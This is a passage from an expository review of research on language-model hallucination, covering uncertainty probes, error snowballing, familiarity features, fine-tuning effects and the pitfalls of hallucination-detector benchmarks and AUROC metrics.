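To check that the probes were not just recognising types of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of the chance of high entropy, typically about 0.9 without the passage, also fell, even though the probe had been trained without passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty. But the passage also supplied the missing fact, so we would expect this result whether uncertainty causes the false statement (the chain) or only accompanies it (the fork).

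A readable signal also does not have to influence the model's behaviour. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The decisions were scored by macro F1, which averages performance over the two choices and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 when simply asked. A probe trained on the unaltered model's processing of the question scored 0.71, and the model itself reached 0.85 after reinforcement learning, without becoming worse at solving problems. The original model therefore had information about whether it would fail, but made little use of it when deciding.

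A more direct test of the causal chain would change the uncertainty signal instead of reading it. Experimenters could keep the question the same, push the hidden state along the direction the semantic entropy probe uses, and count how often the model answers falsely, answers correctly or declines.

### How one wrong token leads to more

A model computes each token from the text before it, so a wrong token can lead to further false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this effect snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

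Both models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time and then justified it. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%. In one case, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The models could therefore often recognise the claims as false, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for them. (The right reply to each of these checks was negative, so a general tendency to answer "no" would inflate the percentages.)

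If uncertainty causes hallucinations, snowballing could explain why some of them are confident. The model might be uncertain about its first token, choose wrongly, and then continue with text that is very likely given that choice. Uncertainty would then have caused the whole false passage, even though the model was uncertain only at the first token.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure the first token's probability, but one of their results suggests that GPT-4 gave the wrong first token a high probability on most questions. If that probability had been only 0.55 on every question, the error rate would have fallen from 100% under greedy decoding to about 56% at a temperature of 0.9. But the actual error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as under greedy decoding.

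Zhang and colleagues argue that the first error comes from a lack of computation, because testing whether a number is prime takes more sequential steps than a transformer can do before producing a single token. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, 10% or less on the prime questions, and 30% or less on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained snowballed claims, because one mistake in the reasoning could lead to others.

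*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to the associations models learn between pieces of text and what tends to follow them. In its explanation, which doesn't refer to uncertainty, a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with the false outcome, as when a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. On this account, a wrong first token would have the same effect whether or not the model had been uncertain about it.

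*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint from a small company, has the best measurements of when uncertainty appears. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write long factual answers, checked the claims against the web, and lined up the token entropy with the start of the first unsupported claim. Entropy rose sharply at that point and fell halfway back within one token.

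Semantic entropy was also lower on the false claims that immediately followed another false claim than on the one that began the run.

| Model | First false claim in a run | Later false claims in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

About 79% of the false claims in this comparison were later claims, so a detector based on semantic entropy would be at its weakest on most of the false claims. These results fit the idea of a brief moment of uncertainty followed by confident error. But even the first false claims had low average entropies, below 0.4 nats, so many of them may have begun with little uncertainty over meanings. A fair test would also compare the start of a false claim with the start of a true one, as it would for the jump in entropy that Deng and colleagues measured.

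Chakrabarti also found that a claim was more likely to be false when the previous claim was false. The risk after a false claim was 1.08 times the risk after a true one in the smallest model and 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the comparison used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would answers that move from well-known matters to obscure ones, since the obscure claims would be next to each other and more likely to be false.

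### Signals of familiarity

When a model lacks a fact, some mechanism must determine whether it declines to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

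The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown" feature on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both features worked across all four types, so they seem to track familiarity in general.

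To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or removed them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities of each type:

- With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the model refused almost every question.
- With the "known" feature strengthened, it refused slightly less often than usual.
- With the "unknown" feature removed from the model's weights, it refused far less often.

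Strengthening random features served as a control. In one case, the normal model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made it refuse to answer a question about a famous player. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention was strong, adding a signal about twice as large as the hidden state.

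The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, copy information about an entity to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to the name when the entity is unknown. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. If the "unknown" feature is wrongly active for a known name, it could therefore keep the model from retrieving a fact it has learned.

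Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has a similar mechanism in which refusal seems to be the default. Features that promote refusal are active whenever a user makes a request, unless features for familiar names suppress them. The refusal features stay active when a user asks about the sport of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and the model apologises. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppress them and the model answers "Basketball". When researchers strengthened the familiar-name features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

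The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The familiarity features were weakly active, presumably because the model had learned his name but not which papers he wrote. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. But they have evidently found only part of the mechanism, because they had to use much stronger changes than occur naturally, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question.

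These experiments are evidence against the chain as a general account. Strengthening the "known" feature leaves the model's information about Wilson Brown unchanged, yet it turns a refusal into a hallucination. On these questions, an internal form of uncertainty *prevents* hallucination, because signals of unfamiliarity lead to a refusal and the model produces a falsehood when they are too weak.

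The experiments don't fully support false familiarity as defined above either, because under that definition the model's distribution over answers should be narrow. Haiku's random choice of sport suggests that its distribution over sports was wide once something had blocked the refusal. If so, missing knowledge made the answer arbitrary, and the familiarity signal determined whether the model gave one. The uncertainty hypothesis would then be right about why the answer varies from "chess" to something else, but wrong about why the model answers at all. Measuring semantic entropy before and after steering would help settle this. A narrow distribution over wrong answers would support false familiarity, while a wide one would mean that the signal had only led the model to give an uncertain guess instead of refusing.

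Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, on questions the model did not refuse. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, the feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to passages about unknown causes and undisclosed details. So the model had some internal sign of uncertainty and still answered, as Qwen3-4B did on the problems it could not solve. Ferrando and colleagues did not report strengthening or weakening this feature, so its influence on the answer is unclear.

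### What models do when they run out of facts

Another way to study the cause is to ask models for answers they can't have. Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions that each have a short list of correct answers, then asked models for more answers than exist. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which have only five. The researchers sorted each item in the model's list as correct, false or a repetition.

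Ivgi and colleagues use the term "fallback behaviors" for repetition, degenerate text (formulaic variations on earlier sentences) and hallucination, which they say occur when models lack knowledge. In their tests, models nearly always listed correct items first, then false ones, and then repeated themselves. Small and briefly trained models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger, longer-trained and instruction-tuned models invented new ones.

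They also asked the Pythia models for lists about invented people, such as the manga drawn by a non-existent Haru Tanemura. False items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than one billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger ones. None of the models declined to answer. There were no facts for any of them to learn, so missing knowledge alone can't explain why some invented more than others. The fork and the chain both need an extra factor, such as the model's ability to write something plausible.

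The demand for 25 items encourages false ones. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the question, the larger Pythia models still gave more false items than the smaller ones (6.2 per list versus 2.9) and fewer repetitions (9.7 versus 16.4). When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of the models gave more false items than before, so asking a model to act on its uncertainty can fail.

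*From Loops to Oops* presents these results as behaviour under uncertainty, but it did not measure uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues introduced it "by construction", choosing questions so that any wrong answer must come from a lack of knowledge. They acknowledge that the uncertainty may not appear in the model's output probabilities, because a model that has settled on a fallback may give its tokens high probability. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the experiment is about ignorance, whereas the Linz hypothesis is about a wide distribution. If a model has no facts about Haru Tanemura and confidently lists the same false titles every time, Ivgi and colleagues would count this as a fallback under uncertainty, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

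### Teaching models unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can directly change what the model knows. Some researchers had suspected that training a model to state facts it does not already know teaches it to make statements without any basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on sets of questions and answers that differed only in their share of facts the model did not know.

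A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave it in answer to ten prompts, either under greedy decoding or in 16 random samples per prompt. Known facts fell into three groups, and the best-known were those the model always gave under greedy decoding. The table shows accuracy on test questions after fine-tuning on only one kind of fact. Short training stops when performance on separate questions peaks, and full training continues until the model has learned all its examples.

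| Fine-tuned on | Best-known facts, short training | Best-known facts, full training | All test questions, short training | All test questions, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known facts | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Unknown facts | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came only once it had learned them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect across all their mixtures with the formula

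accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

where accuracy is in percentage points and both shares are of the whole training set. If half the examples are known and the model has learned only those, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown half as well, accuracy falls to about 36.4%.

After the researchers gave the model extra facts, it made more errors, including on questions it had answered reliably before. This result is hard to reconcile with either the chain or the fork, because missing knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors unless the new facts overwrote the old ones. The researchers also used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination and didn't measure spread, so we can't tell whether the model became uncertain about the old facts or confidently wrong about them.

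A later finding suggests that models can be confident when they make false statements. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that, after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned one person's birthplace might then give it for someone else. If the effect is strong enough, the false answer would have low entropy, as in the earlier experiment in which models confidently reused the correct answer to a similar question.

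*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) comes closer to isolating why a model that doesn't know an answer gives a false one. It found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its answer tends to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. If those answers were specific facts, the model gives a specific and usually false answer. If the researchers relabel these examples with "I don't know", the model learns to say that instead.

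In this experiment, the model is equally ignorant about the test question under both labels, but it makes the false statement under only one. Missing knowledge is therefore not sufficient for hallucination, and training determines how the model responds to it, as the account based on scoring incentives would predict. The spread should also depend on training, since a model that has learned to give specific facts may divide its probability among many of them, while a model that always abstains has no spread. The same training that makes the model guess is therefore partly responsible for the spread, so the causal structure is closer to a fork, where training causes both, than to a chain, where the spread causes the false statement.

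### Changing the distribution directly

Uncertainty-aware beam search reduced hallucination but also removed many correct statements. Chakrabarti tried a more selective intervention in 2026, using a stronger model as a reference. For each possible next token *x*, the disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x)

where *p* is the model's probability and *r* is the stronger model's. If the disagreement is small for most tokens and very large for a few, it has a high variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk. Whenever the models diverged beyond a threshold, the software changed the model's probabilities to reduce this variance while leaving the average disagreement the same. It did this by making tokens with unusual values of δ less likely.

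In six models from three families, the intervention cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Answer length barely changed, and the number of claims changed by at most about 10%, so the models were not just writing less. These figures come from the best setting for each model, so the effect would probably be smaller on new questions.

This large reduction isn't evidence that the model's own uncertainty causes hallucination, because the intervention uses what the stronger model has learned. For example, suppose the two models give these invented probabilities to the next token after "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in". The last column shows the effect of reducing the variance as far as possible.

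| Next token | Model | Stronger model | Disagreement δ | Model after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" (right) | 0.70 | 0.89 | −0.24 | 0.53 |
| "March" (also right) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| "1937" (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0 |

The wrong year disappears, but the model's token entropy falls only from 0.80 to 0.69 nats. The stronger model determines which token is removed. If its probabilities for "March" and "1937" were swapped, the same procedure would remove "1932" instead, even though the original model's uncertainty would be exactly the same. The experiment therefore changes the available knowledge as well as the distribution, so it can't show whether uncertainty causes the false statement or only accompanies it. Chakrabarti doesn't claim that it can, and stresses that this kind of risk can't be seen in the model's own probabilities.

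Another test of the intervention examined snowballing. The software changed the probabilities only between the end of a false claim and the start of the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have come next. The first false claim was still in the text, so it had not made the next one inevitable, and the few words in between affected whether the model continued to hallucinate.

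## How much of hallucination does uncertainty account for?

The percentage of hallucinations that uncertainty accounts for depends on which wrong answers researchers count as hallucinations and which of those they attribute to uncertainty. They make both decisions differently, so the same set of wrong answers can give very different percentages.

The best data on this come from the October 2026 preprint by Kim and colleagues, including Yarin Gal, who helped develop semantic entropy. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if it expresses no doubt.

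### Sorting errors by asking again

Kim and colleagues put factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again in many forms, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions (such as "Return a concise answer only") and five decoding settings. They then gave the question one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
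- **Confabulation:** every version gets a wrong answer, and no reply expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the right answer, and at least one reply expresses doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Similarly, if a model answers at least one version of a question correctly, that is supposed to show that it has learned the fact and failed to use it when it answered other versions wrongly. The paraphrases hardly changed the probability of the right answer on average, so they weren't revealing the answer.

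"Confabulation" here means nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by it, though the two definitions overlap.

| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right drug target on some attempts and a wrong one on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Gives a different wrong birthday each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
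| Gives the same wrong answer to every version | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

"Recoverable error" is a clearer name for what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion, and "persistent error" is a clearer name for what they call a confabulation. A persistent error can be inconsistent, because the wrong answer can change.

A recoverable error doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. For the typical recoverable error, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses right 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 independent attempts.

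### Allowing "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. The first time, they used three instructions that asked only for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction to give the most likely answer but to say "I don't know" if uncertain. These are the resulting shares of all labelled errors:

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
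| Answer only | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The fall from 0.36 to 0.04 suggests that the models were somewhat uncertain when they made most of the persistent errors. They had answered every version of these questions wrongly and without hedging, but they usually expressed doubt once an instruction allowed it. The reverse happened in the experiment where an instruction to guess nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers.

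However, a single uncertain reply was enough to relabel a question. Ten paraphrases and five decoding settings would give 50 replies under the new instruction. If a model said "I don't know" in only 2% of such replies, and the replies were independent, it would have about a 64% chance of saying it at least once in 50 replies. The instruction might also prompt an occasional "I don't know" regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers could test for this by measuring how often the same instruction produces "I don't know" on questions the model reliably gets right.

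The new label also doesn't show what the model first answered. Adding an instruction can't move a question from recoverable to expressed uncertainty, because the earlier right answer still counts. So at least 0.30 of the 0.32 must have come from the persistent errors. Kim and colleagues no longer count these cases as hallucinations, even though the model had answered the original question wrongly and without hedging.

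The share of hallucination that uncertainty accounts for can therefore be almost any size, even with the same models and questions. The table shows the share calculated in six ways from the figures above.

| What counts as a sign of uncertainty | All errors, answer only | All errors, "I don't know" allowed | Errors not labelled as expressed uncertainty, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | 2% | 32% | 0% |
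| Expressed doubt, or a right answer to another version | 64% | 96% | 94% |

The 0% is true by definition, since the last column excludes every question labelled as expressed uncertainty. The 96% overstates the support for the Linz hypothesis, which concerns the spread of answers to a single prompt. A model could be almost certain of a wrong answer to one wording and of the right answer to another, as with the school-project preamble. A persistent error can also come from a very wide distribution, as with the wrong birthdays.

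Published figures are hard to compare for the same reason. Besides the 35% of papers that define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, the audit by Kim and colleagues found 40% that count any factual error, 21% that count text unfaithful to a source and 4% that count text that contradicts itself. Of the 91 papers, 55 treated all incorrect outputs alike. Researchers seem to want finer distinctions. In the survey, 19 of the 24 first authors chose whether the model has the relevant knowledge as among the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations, and 18 chose the cause of the error.

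### What the detectors responded to

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. Seven of the detectors rely on uncertainty, and the table gives their average results. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of hallucination.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
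|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, answer only | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, answer only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty. They don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination, so they treat the high scores in the last column as a failure.

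But nearly all the questions in that column once "I don't know" was allowed had originally received a flat wrong answer, so a detector that gives them a high score correctly flags a false answer. These scores are also some of the better evidence for the uncertainty hypothesis, because the detectors responded more strongly to the questions on which the model would answer "I don't know" under another instruction. The averages fit this reading. Mixing the relabelled questions (0.57) with the few that stayed persistent (0.42) gives about 0.55, close to the 0.54 that the persistent errors scored before the relabelling.

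The differences are not very reliable, however. The standard deviation across the seven detectors was between 0.19 and 0.29, larger than the gaps between most of the scores. The two most striking figures, 0.61 and 50.4%, come from the smallest groups, which contain 2% and 4% of the errors. A miss rate is also hard to interpret on its own, because a detector that flagged half of the answers at random would miss 50% of the errors.

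Still, we would expect uncertainty to be least useful for detecting the errors that stayed persistent, and the kind of signal seems to matter there. Detectors that use the model's words did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on persistent errors. Among the detectors based on uncertainty, those that use the model's internal state did best on persistent errors, and they detected persistent errors better than recoverable ones. Only four methods are in this group, but the result agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes can detect consistent errors.

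Correcting persistent errors was even harder. Methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside facts corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. This suggests that missing facts are not the whole problem, although these methods may not have supplied the right facts.

### Why an AUROC is not a share

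Farquhar and colleagues' mean AUROC of 0.790 measures how well entropy ranks wrong answers above right ones, not the share of hallucinations that uncertainty explains. AUROC can be 1 even if the model was close to certain of every wrong answer, as long as it was more certain of every right one. If right and wrong answers all had an entropy of 1.5 nats, AUROC would be 0.5, even if every error came from a guess.

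An overall AUROC also mixes errors that a detector finds easily with errors it can't find. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers to each question from four models and counted a hallucination if none of the three was right. It called a hallucination repeated if at least two of the answers matched, and varying if all three differed. Two of the models, Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

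The overall AUROC in the last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of error is.

| Model and question set | Share of errors that varied | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B, HotpotQA | 71.5% | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 33.5% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LLaDA 8B, TriviaQA | 22.6% | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

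The first two rows have the same overall AUROC, but the share of errors that varied is more than twice as large in the first row as in the second. Reading the third row's AUROC as a share would attribute 61% of the errors to uncertainty, but fewer than a quarter of them varied.

Across the three question sets, the four models repeated 16% to 77% of their errors. Much of this range comes from differences between the models. Of the 347 questions that Dream and LLaDA both got wrong, LLaDA repeated its answer on 248 and Dream on only 84. So there may be no single share that holds for language models in general.

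The way Darshan and colleagues count errors also makes repeated errors look more common. They leave out every question with at least one right sample, which excludes cases like sotorasib, where the model sometimes gets the answer right. They also require only two matches out of three, and a wrong answer with a probability of only 0.5 will meet that requirement half of the time. Simhi and colleagues used a threshold of certainty instead, and classed 10% to 40% of hallucinations on known questions as certain.

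The large gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error is also partly circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge, because they use disagreement between answers both to define the two kinds and as the detection score. When they measured variation across the full responses instead, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained for every model and question set. Repeated errors are harder to detect, but for the diffusion models, a classifier that used only the steps of a single run still detected them with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

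### Faulty labels and the length of answers

Computing an AUROC requires deciding which answers are right, and in large tests software makes that decision. Many researchers use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Its usual form combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match) and recall (the share of the reference's words that match):

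F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, which gives a score of 0.29. With a common cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination, while the single word "Paris" scores 1.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the effect of labelling mistakes depends on whether they are related to the detector's score. Unrelated mistakes add noise and at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5. But if length, for example, affects both the labels and the score, AUROC is systematically too high or too low.

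The distortion can be large. Suppose a detector simply flags long answers, and we test it on 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with half of each group right. Its true AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If the labelling software wrongly marks 20 of the 25 long right answers as false, the detector's measured AUROC rises to 0.74.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers, using eight uncertainty measures, four models and four question sets. The ranking of the uncertainty measures depended on the labelling method. Measures based only on length did well when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The model judges agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

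*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar distortions from ROUGE. For Mistral-7B on real Google searches, perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's tokens are on average, had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels but only 0.58 with a model judge. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. Repeating each answer's sentences four times, which added no information, raised perplexity's AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.85 to 0.96.

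But *The Illusion of Progress* disagrees with Santilli and colleagues about length, finding that it detected hallucinations almost as well as semantic entropy even when a model judged the answers. When the models saw some worked examples first, the average length of the sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the variation in length scored 0.75 and semantic entropy 0.77. One possible reason is that the judge counted refusals as hallucinations. A polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so length would help to identify it. If so, part of the measured success at detecting hallucinations would come from detecting refusals.

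These problems affect some of the main evidence for the uncertainty hypothesis. Santilli and colleagues list the tests by Kuhn and colleagues and by the Linz group among those that used word overlap. The 0.790 figure is less affected, because Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the sentence-length answers. The Linz group has also worked on the problem, with Ielanskyi and colleagues proposing alternative risk indicators for evaluating uncertainty measures.

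Tests that supply ready-made answers have a different flaw. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six popular test sets put both the right answer and a false one in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. On the two test sets without this flaw, methods that need no labelled examples did about as well as chance. Trained probes reached about 0.91 on one, but no method clearly beat chance on the other, RAGTruth, whose answers come from retrieved documents.

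### Semantic entropy in a broader comparison

*OpenHalDet*, the benchmark from June 2026, avoids some of these flaws by having models write their own answers and GPT-4o-mini label them. It compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets and, unlike *The Illusion of Progress*, excludes abstentions from scoring. The table gives the range of AUROC across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The contradiction score is a version of SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other sampled answers contradict the main one. The trained probe is SAPLMA.

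| Task | Semantic entropy | Contradiction score | Perplexity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
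| Computer code | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.73 |

Semantic entropy did far worse here than in the 2024 tests, and was often close to chance. Uncertainty could still contribute to these errors. The contradiction score used the same sampled answers and did better on every task except code, so the samples contained information that semantic entropy didn't capture. Perplexity, which measures uncertainty over tokens, also beat semantic entropy on question answering with all four models.

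The setup may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. *OpenHalDet* took only five samples per question. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 is absent from five samples about 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten. It also restricted sampling to the most probable tokens, which excludes some rare meanings. The probe, by contrast, was trained on labelled examples from the same datasets.

The trained probe's AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on retrieved documents also conflicts with the finding by Hussain and Kantarcioglu that the same method was close to chance on the same dataset, RAGTruth. They used the dataset's human expert labels, while *OpenHalDet* used labels from GPT-4o-mini, which may partly explain the difference.

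Scores based on a model's internal states can also respond to faults other than falsehood. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), a score called matrix entropy reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most serious mathematical errors, but it also detected incoherent text almost perfectly. On counting errors, the best score reached only 0.65.

Even a careful test may have too few correct answers to rank detectors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) put 200 trivia questions to each of two 3-billion-parameter models. Semantic entropy ranked first of four detectors on Qwen2.5, with an AUROC of 0.89, and last on Llama-3.2, with 0.69. But Qwen2.5 got only five questions right and Llama-3.2 only twelve. Each of Qwen2.5's correct answers determines a fifth of its AUROC, so the change in ranking could easily be due to chance.

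### What an uncertainty filter lets through

The main practical risk is that a filter based on uncertainty will pass hallucinations as safe when the model is certain about them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, 140 are errors the model is uncertain about, and 60 are errors it is certain about. The filter might withhold 90% of the uncertain errors, but only 10% of the certain errors and 10% of the right answers.

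| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 720 |
| Uncertain errors | 140 | 14 |
| Certain errors | 60 | 54 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 20% | 8.6% |
| Share of errors that are certain | 30% | 79% |

The filter is worth having because it cuts the error rate by more than half. But the model is certain about most of the errors that remain, so running the same check again would remove few of them. Users may also trust the remaining answers more because they have passed a check.

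Some errors that models make confidently come from spurious correlations, which are patterns that usually hold in the training data but don't determine the answer in a particular case. For example, a model might infer someone's nationality from their surname. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that as such correlations became stronger, hallucination detectors did worse, both those based on confidence and those that read internal states. Replacing one kind with the other may therefore not solve the problem.

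Kim and colleagues expect that as models learn to abstain, their remaining errors will become harder to detect from their output. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is uncertain will make fewer errors, but it will state most of the remaining ones confidently. Uncertainty would then account for a smaller share of hallucinations, even if it had caused most of the errors that abstention removed.
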